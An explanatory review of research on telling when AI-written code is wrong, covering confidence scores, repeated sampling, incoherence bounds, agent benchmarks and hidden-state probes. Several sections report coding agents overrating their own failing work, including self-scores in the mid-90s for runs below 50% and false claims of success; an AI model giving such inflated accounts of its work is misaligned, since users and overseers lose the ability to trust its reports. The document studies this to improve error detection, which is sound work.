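The difficulty may lie in combining a long program's many token probabilities into one score. Code classification avoids that problem because the answer is a single label. In *Beyond Confidence*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) trained seven models on two such tasks: labeling C functions as vulnerable or clean, and predicting whether a contest program would work, give wrong output, run out of time or crash. They tested 13 confidence and uncertainty scores and three recalibration methods for use in deferral, where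 the system passes doubtful cases to a person or another tool.

The measure of a score's usefulness for deferral was the accuracy of the accepted predictions, averaged over all levels of rejection. Rejecting predictions at random would give a model's ordinary accuracy. For CodeBERT, a small model for code, that was about 63.3% on the functions in the vulnerability task. Several scores raised the average to about 75.4%, so they did help to choose which predictions to keep. Recalibration reduced the calibration error of one of them, entropy, from 12.9% to 2.2%, but the average stayed near 75.4%.

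On the contest programs, isotonic regression cut the calibration error of a score called mutual information from 72.1% to 0.1% for CodeBERT. But rejecting predictions based on the recalibrated score gave the seven models average accuracies of 77 to 84%. Their ordinary accuracy was 76 to 85%, so rejecting predictions at random would have done about as well.

A better ranking needs more information than the original score contains. *When to Answer and When to Defer* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) reports preliminary results for a method that uses the model's raw scores for all the labels to predict whether a label is right. Because the method uses several scores for each prediction, it can change the order in which predictions are ranked. On the contest-program task, accuracy was above 90% when 80% of predictions were accepted. The paper does not report the accuracy from using ordinary confidence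 to accept the same share, so the size of the gain is unclear.

The same paper reports over 70% accuracy on MBPP+ when accepting 80% of the generated programs, using a version of Platt scaling that penalises confident errors more heavily. This is less impressive given that DeepSeek-Coder's overall pass rate was 66.1% in the larger study. CodeLlama's pass rate was 46.0%, so even a perfect ranking could reach only 57.5% (46 passing programs among 80 accepted), and the reported figure must come from a different model or set-up. The method also still adjusts confidence with a rising curve, which cannot improve the ranking.

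Hidden states may also carry information about whether a program is correct. In an exploratory test, Rathnasuriya and Yang ran programs from HumanEval+ back through CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder. At each layer, they calculated the effective rank of the hidden states, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the vectors vary. Failing programs had a higher effective rank in many of the middle and later layers. This could mean that the models represent something about correctness that their output probabilities do not show. But longer programs supply more vectors, which could raise the effective rank on its own, and the researchers do not report correcting for length. They also give no AUC, so it's hard to compare this measure with the others or with the trained detectors discussed later.

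### Confidence stated in words

Users can also ask the model to judge its own work, or to decline when it is unsure. Rathnasuriya and Yang told four models to write code only if they were more than 95% confident, and otherwise to reply "I don't know". In the case they describe, OpenCoder was asked to check whether a number is the difference of two squares, and instead of declining, it wrote a program that checks for a sum of two squares. They saw the same tendency to answer in all four models but do not report how often the models declined. Ordinary benchmarks may encourage models to answer when unsure, since they give no credit for declining.

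Larger models can learn to decline tasks, at least when they see their failures. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine BigCodeBench tasks as paid contracts. A working program earned a dollar, a failing one cost a dollar, and declining cost nothing. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve about half of them. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious but no better at telling which tasks it could solve. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly everything and made roughly no profit.

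All the models that Barkan and colleagues tested overestimated their chances of success, although most did better than guessing at predicting which tasks they could do. Newer and larger models were generally no better at these predictions, but successive Claude models did improve. The models' decisions made sense given their estimates, so the poor results came mainly from the estimates.

The problem remains when a model can inspect finished code. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 repairs to real software projects from SWE-bench Pro. A second agent built on the same model then reviewed each patch without running it and stated the probability that the patch was correct.

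| Model | Tasks solved | Average stated probability | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |

Across all the ways Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates, 62% of the estimates for failing tasks were 0.7 or higher, so most of the errors were confident by this measure. As with CodeLlama, seeing the finished work did not improve the estimates. Those that agents made before anyone had attempted the task had slightly higher AUCs for all three models (0.62, 0.53 and 0.64), though with 100 tasks the differences could be chance. In one case, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because it could not confirm the name of a setting in the Chromium browser. After seeing a plausible patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

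Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs lowered its estimates. For Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, the estimates fell more on failing patches than on passing ones, and the AUC rose to 0.57 and 0.64, again within the range of chance. For GPT-5.2-Codex, they fell equally on both, so the instruction did not help tell passing and failing patches apart. Platt scaling corrected that model's overconfidence better, reducing its calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding instruction.

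Results for more recent models are mixed. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked coding agents to rebuild programs from a compiled version and its documentation, then estimate their own score from 0 to 100. The true score was the share of hidden tests that passed. In this preliminary study, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself scores in the mid-90s for several runs that scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, but its true scores averaged 96.8%, so it had almost no room to overrate itself. When rebuilding the PHP language went badly, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 both estimated about 70%, but their true scores were 7% and 14.5%, respectively.

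By contrast, *AutoformBench* (2026) found almost no false reports when agents translated advanced mathematics into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, said at the end of each run whether they had succeeded. Their reports were right in 2,959 of 2,969 cases, and all ten mistakes were false claims of success. Lean's checker probably explains much of the difference. An agent that can run it does not have to rely on its own impression, whereas the agents that rebuilt programs could not run the hidden tests.

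This contrast also limits what we can conclude about current systems from the token-level results. The four models behind the most detailed results have 7 to 8 billion parameters and write each program in one go, while an agent can run its code and revise it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model with token-level results above, dates from 2025. Of these measures, only confidence stated in words has results for models from late 2026, and it still fails badly on some tasks without a reliable check.

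### More attempts at the same task

If confidence does not show which programs are wrong, a user with a test suite can keep generating programs until one passes. Rathnasuriya and Yang sampled 50 programs per MBPP+ task from each of their four models. The number of unsolved tasks fell quickly at first and then levelled off. After 50 attempts, about 90 of the 378 tasks remained unsolved for CodeLlama, 57 for DeepSeek-Coder, and 45 to 50 for each of the other two models.

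On most tasks, a model either succeeded reliably or never succeeded. Extra attempts at the unsolved tasks only produced more wrong programs. Even when some of the 50 programs were right, a user without good tests would have had to work out which ones.

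## When repeated runs give the same wrong answer

A user without tests can still compare a model's answers across repeated runs and distrust those that vary. A model can go wrong in many ways, so wrong answers should differ between runs more than right ones do. This check fails when the model makes the same mistake on every run.

### Voting over five runs

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions about code, such as whether a function can return a negative number, and 40% of its single answers are wrong. In one version of this example, every run has a 40% chance of error, whatever happened on the other runs. A majority vote over five runs then errs when three, four or five of them are wrong:

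10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ = 0.230 + 0.077 + 0.010 = 0.317

In the other version, the model is wrong on every run for 40% of the questions and right on every run for the rest. A single run per question could not tell the two versions apart, but five runs give very different results:

| | Independent errors | Recurring errors |
|---|---|---|
| Single answers that are wrong | 40% | 40% |
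| Majority votes that are wrong | 31.7% | 40% |
| Questions on which all five runs agree | 8.8% | 100% |
| Unanimous votes that are wrong | 11.6% | 40% |

A unanimous vote across five runs is rare and fairly trustworthy when errors are independent, but when the same error recurs in every run, the vote is always unanimous and the user learns nothing from the four extra runs.

Independent errors are harder to spot when a question has only two possible answers, because any two wrong runs must agree. If wrong answers never matched, at least two of the five runs would share the right answer on 91.3% of the questions. On the rest, no two runs would agree, which would be a clear warning. Programs are closer to this case because there are many ways to write a faulty one. But runs can still agree on a wrong answer if the model keeps making the same mistake.

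### Disagreement proves an error

Two programs can look different and still do the same thing, so they have to be compared by running them. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2026) turns this comparison into a measure with a guarantee. For a given task, the error E is the probability that a program written by the model gives a wrong output on a randomly generated input. The incoherence I is the probability that two programs the model wrote independently give different outputs on such an input. Unlike the error, the incoherence can be measured without knowing the correct outputs.

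A short argument connects the two. If two programs give different outputs for the same input, at least one of them must be wrong. The probability of disagreement is therefore no higher than the probability that the first program is wrong or the second one is. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of two events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Each program is wrong with probability E, so

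I ≤ E + E = 2E

The error rate is therefore at least half the incoherence. In the voting example with independent errors, two runs disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), so the error rate must be at least 24%, and it is actually 40%.

Disagreement between runs proves that something is wrong, but the inequality puts no upper limit on the error, so agreement doesn't prove that the program is correct. A model that writes the same wrong program every time has an incoherence of 0 and can have an error of 1.

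Valentin and colleagues state their theorem the same way, calling incoherence a lower bound on the error and saying that it never produces false positives. But they also show that enough comparisons without a disagreement make high incoherence unlikely, and present this as a way to "certify that Coder generates correct programs", where Coder is their name for the model. Low incoherence cannot certify that, because programs can agree and still be wrong.

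The guarantee of no false positives also requires every input to have only one correct output. If the task is to find any route through a maze, two correct programs may return different routes. Valentin and colleagues rule this out by assuming a single reference program that defines the correct output.

### How much agreement is worth in practice

Agreement between runs can be evidence of correctness, though not proof. Valentin and colleagues had 16 models write ten programs for each task in HumanEval and in a 426-task version of MBPP, and ran the programs on 1,000 generated inputs per task. Among tasks where a model made errors, its programs disagreed on 66% in HumanEval and 69% in MBPP, so checking for disagreement would have missed the errors on about a third of them. When the programs agreed, an average of 5% of outputs were wrong on HumanEval, compared with 11% over all tasks. On MBPP,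 the figures were 19% and 30%.

Generating more programs per task exposes more errors, but with diminishing returns. For GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs per task exposed 40% of the tasks with errors, ten exposed 72% and fifty exposed 81%. Raising the temperature had about as large an effect. With ten programs, the share rose from 54% at a temperature of 0.2 to 81% at a temperature of 1. Agreement at a low temperature is therefore weaker evidence that the answer is correct, because the model's outputs vary less.

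The averages hide large differences between models. An earlier version of the paper, *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025), gives results for each one. These are four of them on HumanEval:

| Model | Average error | Tasks with errors where programs disagreed | Average error when programs agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 21.4% | 92% | 2.6% |
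| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 70% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder R1 | 7.2% | 75% | 1.8% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 6.3% | 30% | 6.0% |

Claude 4 Opus made the fewest errors of the four, but agreement between its programs was almost no indication of whether they were right. When all ten programs agreed, Llama 3 8B had a lower error than Claude 4 Opus. Some of a strong model's remaining errors may come from ambiguous tasks or faulty reference programs, a risk that Valentin and colleagues acknowledge. That can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-Coder R1 had a similar overall error and far fewer undetected errors.

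Valentin and colleagues also suggest ranking models by incoherence, which is how often a model's programs for the same task give different results. This would make reference solutions unnecessary. The ranking closely matched the ranking by correctness, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.94, but it favours models that repeat the same errors. On MBPP, Claude 4 Sonnet had the lowest average incoherence (4.5%, compared with 8.1% for DeepSeek-Coder R1), even though its average error was higher than DeepSeek-Coder R1's (26.9% compared with 22.9%).

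### Groups of programs that behave alike

Incoherence compares programs two at a time, while *Code-MUE* (2026) examines how a whole set of programs divides into groups. Ren, Xue and colleagues sample 100 programs per task at a temperature of 1 and run them on up to 20 inputs. Some inputs are extreme values, such as zero or an empty list, and a language model suggests more typical ones. For every pair of programs, they calculate the share of inputs on which both behave the same.

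These shares fill a table with one row and one column per program. Dividing the table by the number of programs, N, gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λₖ add up to 1, and the uncertainty score is

U = −Σₖ λₖ ln λₖ / ln N

When programs behave identically within each group and never match across groups, the eigenvalues are each group's share of the programs. Four programs that split into two pairs have eigenvalues of ½ and ½, which gives U = ln 2 / ln 4 = 0.5. A three-to-one split gives 0.41, four different programs give 1, and four identical programs give 0. U does not depend on which group is right.

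Ren and colleagues tested eight models on four benchmarks. Higher uncertainty correlated with lower success in every case, with coefficients from −0.50 to −0.99, while average token probability had almost no correlation with success. The best result was for GPT-4.1-mini on HumanEval, where 94% of its programs passed, so few errors could recur.

They also calculated an AUC for tasks instead of individual programs, counting a task as solved if at least one of its 100 programs passed. On MBPP, the AUC was between 0.79 and 0.90. By the formula 2 × (1 − AUC), even an AUC of 0.90 allows up to 20% of unsolved tasks to look just like solved ones. For Qwen2.5-7B on HumanEval, the AUC was only 0.64, which allows up to 72%. Few users would generate 100 programs for every task. In a test of smaller samples, the AUC fell from 0.78 with 100 programs to 0.77 with 25 and 0.64 with five.

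The same comparison can be used to select the program that behaves most like the others. The accuracy of this choice was often above 80%, but the calculation left out tasks on which every run was wrong.

The uncertainty measure should fail when most runs make the same mistake, and Ren and colleagues found such cases. One HumanEval task asks for the even digits between two numbers. DeepSeek-Coder kept writing programs that return even integers, including 10 and 12, which are not digits. The uncertainty score was 0.0485, close to the minimum, but none of the programs passed. Ren and colleagues suspect that the model has seen far more code for finding even integers than even digits. They describe such errors as very common among tasks where uncertainty was near zero and no program passed, but do not give a count.

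The score can also be high when the programs share the right idea. In a task about counting numbers that start or end with 1, the model's programs checked every number in turn and timed out on large inputs. Two programs that time out never count as agreeing, because neither produces an output to compare. Unlike incoherence, a high score does not prove that any output is wrong.

### Recurring errors in larger models

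It is unclear whether the problem will fade as models improve. The most direct evidence comes from trivia and science questions, not code. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted an error as recurring if 15 sampled answers and the greedy answer all had the same wrong meaning. Among Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between runs, but the number of recurring errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Recurring errors therefore made up a greater share of the larger models' errors.

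A score based on variation between samples had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on the recurring ones. The low AUC on recurring errors follows almost directly from the definition, since these errors have no variation to measure. Token probability also did worse on recurring errors, with an AUC of 0.46 to 0.63 instead of 0.65 to 0.86. This result is more informative because token probability does not compare runs.

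Asking a different model may work better than asking the same one again. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made recurring errors.

### Coding agents that always submit and always fail

A coding agent reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps before it submits a patch. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) gave four models 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with five runs per task. The tasks are real bug reports, ten from each of five Python projects. All four models used mini-SWE-agent, a simple program that lets a model type commands, with a temperature of 0.5 and a limit of 250 steps.

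The test-passing rate here is the share of runs whose patches pass the tests. SWE-bench calls this the "resolve rate", but that term could be confused with the resolved answers of Chen and colleagues, which are unrelated and depend on a model's hidden states. A silent semantic failure is a task on which the agent submits a patch in all five runs and every patch fails the tests.

| Model | Runs with a patch | Test-passing rate | Silent semantic failures (of 50 tasks) | Share of all failing runs |
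|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 | 80% |

GPT-5 always submitted a patch, so checking only whether it finished would have revealed no failures. Gemini submitted least often, but about 71% of its patches passed, compared with 44% for GPT-5. Mehta describes Gemini as failing honestly, which may be generous, because it got stuck repeating the same commands on all five tasks where it never submitted anything.

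GPT-5's failures were concentrated on the same tasks. It failed all five runs on 19 of the 50 tasks, whereas about three would be expected if every run had an independent 44% chance of passing. Some clustering is natural because tasks differ in difficulty, but it limits how much a user gains by trying again. Counting a task as solved when any of three runs passed raised GPT-5's rate from 44% to 58%, compared with about 82% if the runs had been independent.

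### Whether the wrong patches are the same

Five failing patches are not necessarily five copies of one mistake. Mehta compared the text of the patches and concluded that agents arrive at nearly identical wrong fixes. On a scale where 1 means identical text, the average similarities were as follows:

| Model | Silent semantic failures, same task | Patches for different tasks | All tasks, same task |
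|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.31 |

Patches for different tasks usually edit different files, so the large contrast between the first two columns is unsurprising. The last column is a fairer comparison, assuming it uses the same measure. For three of the four models, the wrong patches were slightly less alike than that model's patches in general. Two other measures, of shared code tokens and similar meaning, also use only different tasks as a baseline. Mehta did find that patches were more similar in silent semantic failures than in tasks where the agent failed every time and sometimes submitted nothing. It would be more useful to compare them with patches from tasks the agent solved every time, and better still to compare what the patched programs do,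 as in the work on incoherence.

In one case, Claude misread a bug report the same way on all five runs. The report, for the astronomy library Astropy, concerned an automatic conversion of certain arrays, and the official fix removes the conversion. Claude kept it and added a warning that it would change in future, taking 30 to 50 steps each time. GPT-5 made the same choice in seven steps. Libraries often announce a change before making it, so a reviewer could easily find this patch sensible.

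### Remedies that did not work

Mehta tried two instructions meant to catch a misreading before the agent edited any code. The first told the agent to state its understanding of the bug and its plan. The test-passing rate went from 65.2% to 64.8% for Claude and from 44.4% to 46.0% for GPT-5. The second, tried only on GPT-5, told the agent to write and run a small failing test first. The rate was 44.0%, even though the agent took an average of 17.2 steps instead of 10.5. An agent that has misread the bug will presumably write a test for the wrong behaviour and then a patch that passes it.

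The second instruction reduced GPT-5's silent semantic failures from 19 to 16. However, six of its 250 runs now ended without a patch, and one such run is enough to remove a task from the count, so the drop may not mean that GPT-5 fixed more bugs.

Mehta also tested whether agents notice when no change is needed. For ten tasks, Mehta applied the official fix in advance but still gave the agent the original bug report. The right response was to submit no changes, yet the models submitted a patch on 60 to 90% of runs. GPT-5 did best, at 60%. Any change counted as a mistake, even a harmless one such as an extra test. The result therefore shows a strong tendency to edit, but Mehta does not report how many of the patches broke anything.

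Mehta also suggests treating short runs as a warning sign, since tasks with shorter runs were somewhat more likely to be silent semantic failures (a correlation of −0.26). But this correlation pools models whose runs differ greatly in length. GPT-5 averaged 10.5 steps and Gemini 78.5, so run length partly reflects which model was used. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) studied 9,374 runs by 19 agents and found that failed runs tended to be longer than successful ones within a single agent, but shorter when different agents were compared on the same task. A user who distrusts short runs from a single agent could therefore be rejecting the better ones.

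### Shared failures and faulty tests

A second model may be less useful for these tasks than for trivia questions. The overlap Mehta reports between GPT-5 and Llama 4 implies that Llama 4 also had silent semantic failures on about 17 of the 19 tasks where GPT-5 did. Llama 4 failed this way so often that 12 or 13 shared failures would be expected by chance, so the excess is modest. The two models may also have made different mistakes on the same task, in which case each could still expose the other's errors.

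On eight of the 50 tasks, every model failed on every run. Mehta calls such tasks interpretation traps, where the obvious reading of the bug report leads away from the real fix. Data from Mehtiyev and Assunção give some support for this. All the agents failed the same 55 of the 500 tasks, and 12 of those needed only a small change to one file. The best agent found the right file for all 12 and edited it for ten, but still failed. Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute the failures to gaps in the agents' understanding of how the software fits together.

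The tests may also be at fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) found faulty tests in 59.4% of 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed. If an agent repeatedly submits a good patch and a faulty test rejects it, the result looks the same as a silent semantic failure. All eight unsolved tasks are among GPT-5's 19, because it submitted a patch on every run. Some other model passed the tests at least once on each of the other 11, so those failures are harder to blame on the tests, unless the other model remembered the published fix. That can happen, since OpenAI got Claude Opus 4.5 to quote the code that the official fix removes in the Astropy task.

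The set-up may explain part of GPT-5's result. On Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, which uses mini-SWE-agent on all 500 tasks, GPT-5 passes the tests on 69% of tasks, compared with 44% in Mehta's study. Gemini 3.1 Pro also scores much higher on the leaderboard (78.8% against 50%), but Claude 4.5 Sonnet scores only slightly higher (70% against 65%). Harder tasks alone would probably have lowered all three scores by similar amounts, so different model settings may have played a part.

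Newer models also score much higher than this. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97% on the same leaderboard and GPT-5.6 Sol 96.2%. At 97%, 15 of the 500 tasks fail, so silent semantic failures can affect at most about 3% of this benchmark, compared with 38% of Mehta's tasks for GPT-5. Vals AI publishes a single score for each model and set-up, which doesn't show whether the same 15 tasks would fail on every run.

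## Reading errors from a model's hidden states

Token probabilities and repeated runs both rely on a model's output, so they miss errors that leave no sign there. Hidden states contain far more numbers than the output, and some of those numbers might differ between right and wrong programs even when the output probabilities look the same. The effective-rank comparison by Rathnasuriya and Yang suggested such a difference but did not produce a usable detector. Other researchers have trained detectors that perform better than most output scores, but their results depend heavily on how the test is set up.

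### Training a detector

To build a linear probe, a researcher starts with a set of programs and their test results. The researcher feeds each program to a model, saves the hidden state at one position and layer, and fits a weight for each number in that state. The weighted sum should be high for programs that passed and low for programs that failed. This requires enough labelled programs to fit the weights and access to the hidden states, which users of commercial models normally don't have.

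A probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred examples by chance, so only its results on new tasks are evidence that it works. Trying eight layers on the test tasks and reporting the best one will also overstate the probe's performance, so the layer has to be chosen on other tasks.

Even a clean test can mislead if tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose a model passes 90 of 100 easy tasks and 10 of 100 hard ones, and a detector assigns one high risk score to every program for a hard task and one low score to every program for an easy task. A randomly chosen wrong program then scores as riskier than a randomly chosen right one in 81% of pairs and ties with it in 18%. Counting ties as half, the AUC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90, even though the detector uses only task difficulty and cannot distinguish a right program from a wrong one for the same task.

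### Predicting failure before any code exists

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Signals in LLM Hidden States*, tested a probe on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, which attempted 444 LiveCodeBench tasks once each. The probe's only input was the hidden state at the last position of the prompt, before the model had written anything. For each of 50 random splits, Di Cicco trained the probe on 80% of the tasks and chose the layer using only those tasks. The average AUC on the remaining tasks was 0.931.

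Harder LiveCodeBench tasks tend to have longer descriptions, so the probe might have been measuring only prompt length. To check this, Di Cicco fitted each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state as a linear function of prompt length and subtracted the fitted value. The probe's AUC fell only to 0.911, while a classifier that used length alone reached 0.754. Three kinds of more flexible classifier did no better with length alone.

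The hidden state therefore predicts success much better than length does. But length is only a rough measure of difficulty. LiveCodeBench labels its tasks easy, medium or hard, so a better test would be how well the probe predicts success within each group. The probe can identify tasks that are likely to go wrong, but no control would let it pick out the faulty programs. It scores a task before the model writes a program, so ten programs written for the same task all get the same score.

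In a second experiment, Di Cicco gave the model its own failed program with the error message and had it try again, and it succeeded in 128 of 236 cases. Di Cicco measured how the hidden state at the end of the prompt shifted between the two attempts, and compared the average shift for successful and failed repairs. The difference had a length of 9.76, against an average of 3.64 when the success and failure labels were shuffled, and none of 1,000 shuffles came close. But three features of the repair prompt also differed between the two groups, and controlling for them removed nearly all of the difference, so it came mostly from the prompt and was not a sign of a coming repair.

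### Comparing programs for the same task

Difficulty matters much less when all the programs under comparison answer the same task. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, built their detector this way:

1. They paired a benchmark's reference solution with a failing program for the same task, and saved the hidden state at the end of each at every layer.
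2. They subtracted one state from the other, so that whatever the two had in common, including the task, largely cancelled out.
3. At each layer, they used principal component analysis to find the direction along which these differences vary most. The labels determined which end of it stood for correct code.
4. They chose the best layer on separate tasks. The score of a new program is the dot product of its hidden state with the direction at that layer.

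Each new task in the test came with the reference solution and three failed attempts by other models. A method succeeded if it gave the reference solution the highest score, and guessing would succeed about a quarter of the time. The table shows how often each method succeeded. For stated confidence, it gives the better of two methods, a seven-step rating and a true-or-false question. Both also use the probability of the model's reply.

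| Model | Benchmark | Token probability | Stated confidence | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | BigCodeBench | 5.7% | 28.9% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | BigCodeBench | 5.0% | 41.1% | 54.4% |
| CodeLlama | BigCodeBench | 4.8% | 24.7% | 50.3% |
| OpenCoder | BigCodeBench | 6.4% | 27.3% | 56.3% |
| Mistral | HumanEval | 21.3% | 40.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | HumanEval | 36.8% | 7.0% | 60.7% |
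| CodeLlama | HumanEval | 21.3% | 28.9% | 41.4% |
| OpenCoder | HumanEval | 36.5% | 31.0% | 44.0% |

The score from the hidden states did best in every row. In one HumanEval task, the program must sum the odd numbers at even positions in a list, but a failed attempt steps through the odd positions instead. The score from the hidden states favoured the reference solution over this attempt. CodeLlama gave the failed attempt a higher probability than the reference solution, and its stated confidence didn't favour the right program either.

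The first column of results shows that token probability picked the right program on BigCodeBench about 5% of the time, far less often than guessing would. In this test the right program is always the benchmark's own solution and language models wrote all the wrong ones, so token probability may mostly reflect how much the code reads like a model's. The training pairs have the same imbalance, so a direction fitted to them could partly separate reference solutions from model-written code, whether or not the code works.

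Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues also ranked ten programs that each model had written itself, where this shortcut is not available. On HumanEval, their best ranking improved on a single attempt by an average of 21.3%, compared with 17.7% for RankEF, a separate model trained on the results of running code. On BigCodeBench, the improvement was 51.1%, but a random ranking gave 32.5%. The hidden states therefore seem to help choose between model-written programs, but by less than the table suggests.

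### Pairs that differ by a single fault

In a follow-up, *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) made the training pairs as alike as possible. They introduced one small fault into each reference solution, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, and kept the altered programs that failed their tests. If differences in style had been obscuring the signal, these pairs should have made it clearer.

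On new BigCodeBench pairs of the same kind, the resulting direction ranked the intact program higher 83.3% of the time. On the earlier test, with independent attempts at the same task, it ranked the correct program higher only 19.6% of the time, worse than guessing, while directions trained on independent attempts averaged 56.7%. The gap was much smaller on HumanEval, where the first direction scored 47.6% and those trained on independent attempts scored 52.8%.

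This would be expected if the original direction relied partly on style, but it doesn't prove that it did, because artificial faults may look different from models' own mistakes, as Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues acknowledge. Part of the loss also came from choosing the wrong layer. Using BigCodeBench's own programs to choose the layer raised accuracy from 19.6% to 32.9%, still far below 56.7%. Recognising a damaged copy of a good program is evidently a different problem from judging an independent attempt, which is what users mostly have to do.

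The directions also transfer poorly to new tasks. Averaged over many set-ups, directions trained and tested on BigCodeBench chose the right program 52% of the time. Training on MBPP+ instead lowered this to 35%, and training on tasks invented by a language model lowered it to 22%. On HumanEval, the corresponding figures were 50%, 43% and 42%.

The best set-up changes with the benchmark too. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues got better results from a simpler direction, the average hidden state for right programs minus the average for wrong ones. On BigCodeBench it scored 71 to 77% when they averaged the hidden states over all the code, and 48 to 54% with only the last position. On HumanEval the last position was better, scoring 65 to 75%, compared with 50 to 64% for averaging. A developer would therefore need labelled programs similar to the ones the detector will check, both to train it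 and to decide where to read the hidden states.

### Finding the lines that need editing

A reviewer can learn little from a single score about where to look in a long program. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, trained probes to estimate the probability that each line or token will need editing. To get labels, they had stronger models repair failing programs with as few changes as possible, and used the reference solution when that didn't work. They labeled whatever the repair changed as needing an edit. In one of their examples, the only faulty token in a program is a `>=`.

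They measured the probes with the Brier Skill Score, which compares a forecast's Brier score with that of a constant forecast. If a share p of the lines need editing, giving every line the probability p has a Brier score of p(1 − p), and

skill = (p(1 − p) − Brier score of the probe) / p(1 − p)

A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the constant forecast, and negative values are worse. Rathnasuriya and Yang's best skill on MBPP+ after recalibration is 0.041. Gros and Devanbu report a skill of about 0.2 for edited lines.

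In an invented example, 24 of 120 lines need editing, so the constant forecast has a Brier score of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A probe gives 20 lines a probability of 0.60, and 12 of them need editing. It gives the other 100 lines a probability of 0.12, and 12 of those need editing too. Its Brier score is 0.128, so its skill is 0.2. A reviewer who read only the 20 flagged lines would find half of the lines that need editing after reading a sixth of the code. That saves time, but it would be unwise to skip the other 100 lines, because they contain the other half.

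The probes read the hidden states of a small model that has been given the code, even when a much larger model wrote it. A user can therefore run an open model over code from a commercial one without needing access to the commercial model's hidden states. The signal comes from how the small model processes the code, so it need not reflect anything inside the model that made the mistake.

Task difficulty could also account for some of the skill here. The GPT-4o data include 822 programs that passed without edits and 546 that were repaired. From the published counts, roughly 2% of the tokens in the model's HumanEval+ programs needed editing, compared with about half in its programs for RepoCod-s, a set of tasks from real software projects. By a rough calculation, a forecast based only on which benchmark each program came from would have a skill of about 0.06 on the pooled tokens. A probe could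 gain the same advantage by detecting the kind of task, without locating any faults.

The labels are also less precise for hard problems. Model-made repairs changed 16% of the tokens on average in GPT-4o's HumanEval+ programs but 46% in its LiveCodeBench programs, so the labels there mark nearly half the program as needing edits. Another 407 failing programs, which may well include some of the worst misunderstandings, had no usable repair and were dropped from the data. A probe trained only on code showed signs of detecting errors in ordinary text, but only after Gros and Devanbu rescaled its probabilities for the new material.

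### A detector based on two readouts

None of these detectors separates confident errors from uncertain ones. The detector of Chen and colleagues comes closer, because it uses the same two readouts, the linear probe and context-stripped decoding, that they used to define misresolved answers. It needs no answer key when it checks a new program. From the last quarter of the layers, it calculates

ρ = (1 − h) × (1 − d) × a

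Here h is the average entropy of the digit probabilities from context-stripped decoding, scaled so that 0 means all the probability is on one digit and 1 means it is spread evenly over ten. The quantity d is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the probabilities from the two readouts. It measures how far each distribution lies from their average, and is scaled to run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The last quantity, a, is the share of layers at which both readouts have the same top digit. Because the three terms are multiplied, one low term makes the whole score low.

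The opening example, where the right answer is 3 and the model replies 7, can show how the terms behave. The values are invented:

| What the late layers show | h | d | a | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both readouts favour 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.81 |
| Decoding favours 7, the probe favours 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Decoding favours no digit | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Both readouts favour 7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.81 |

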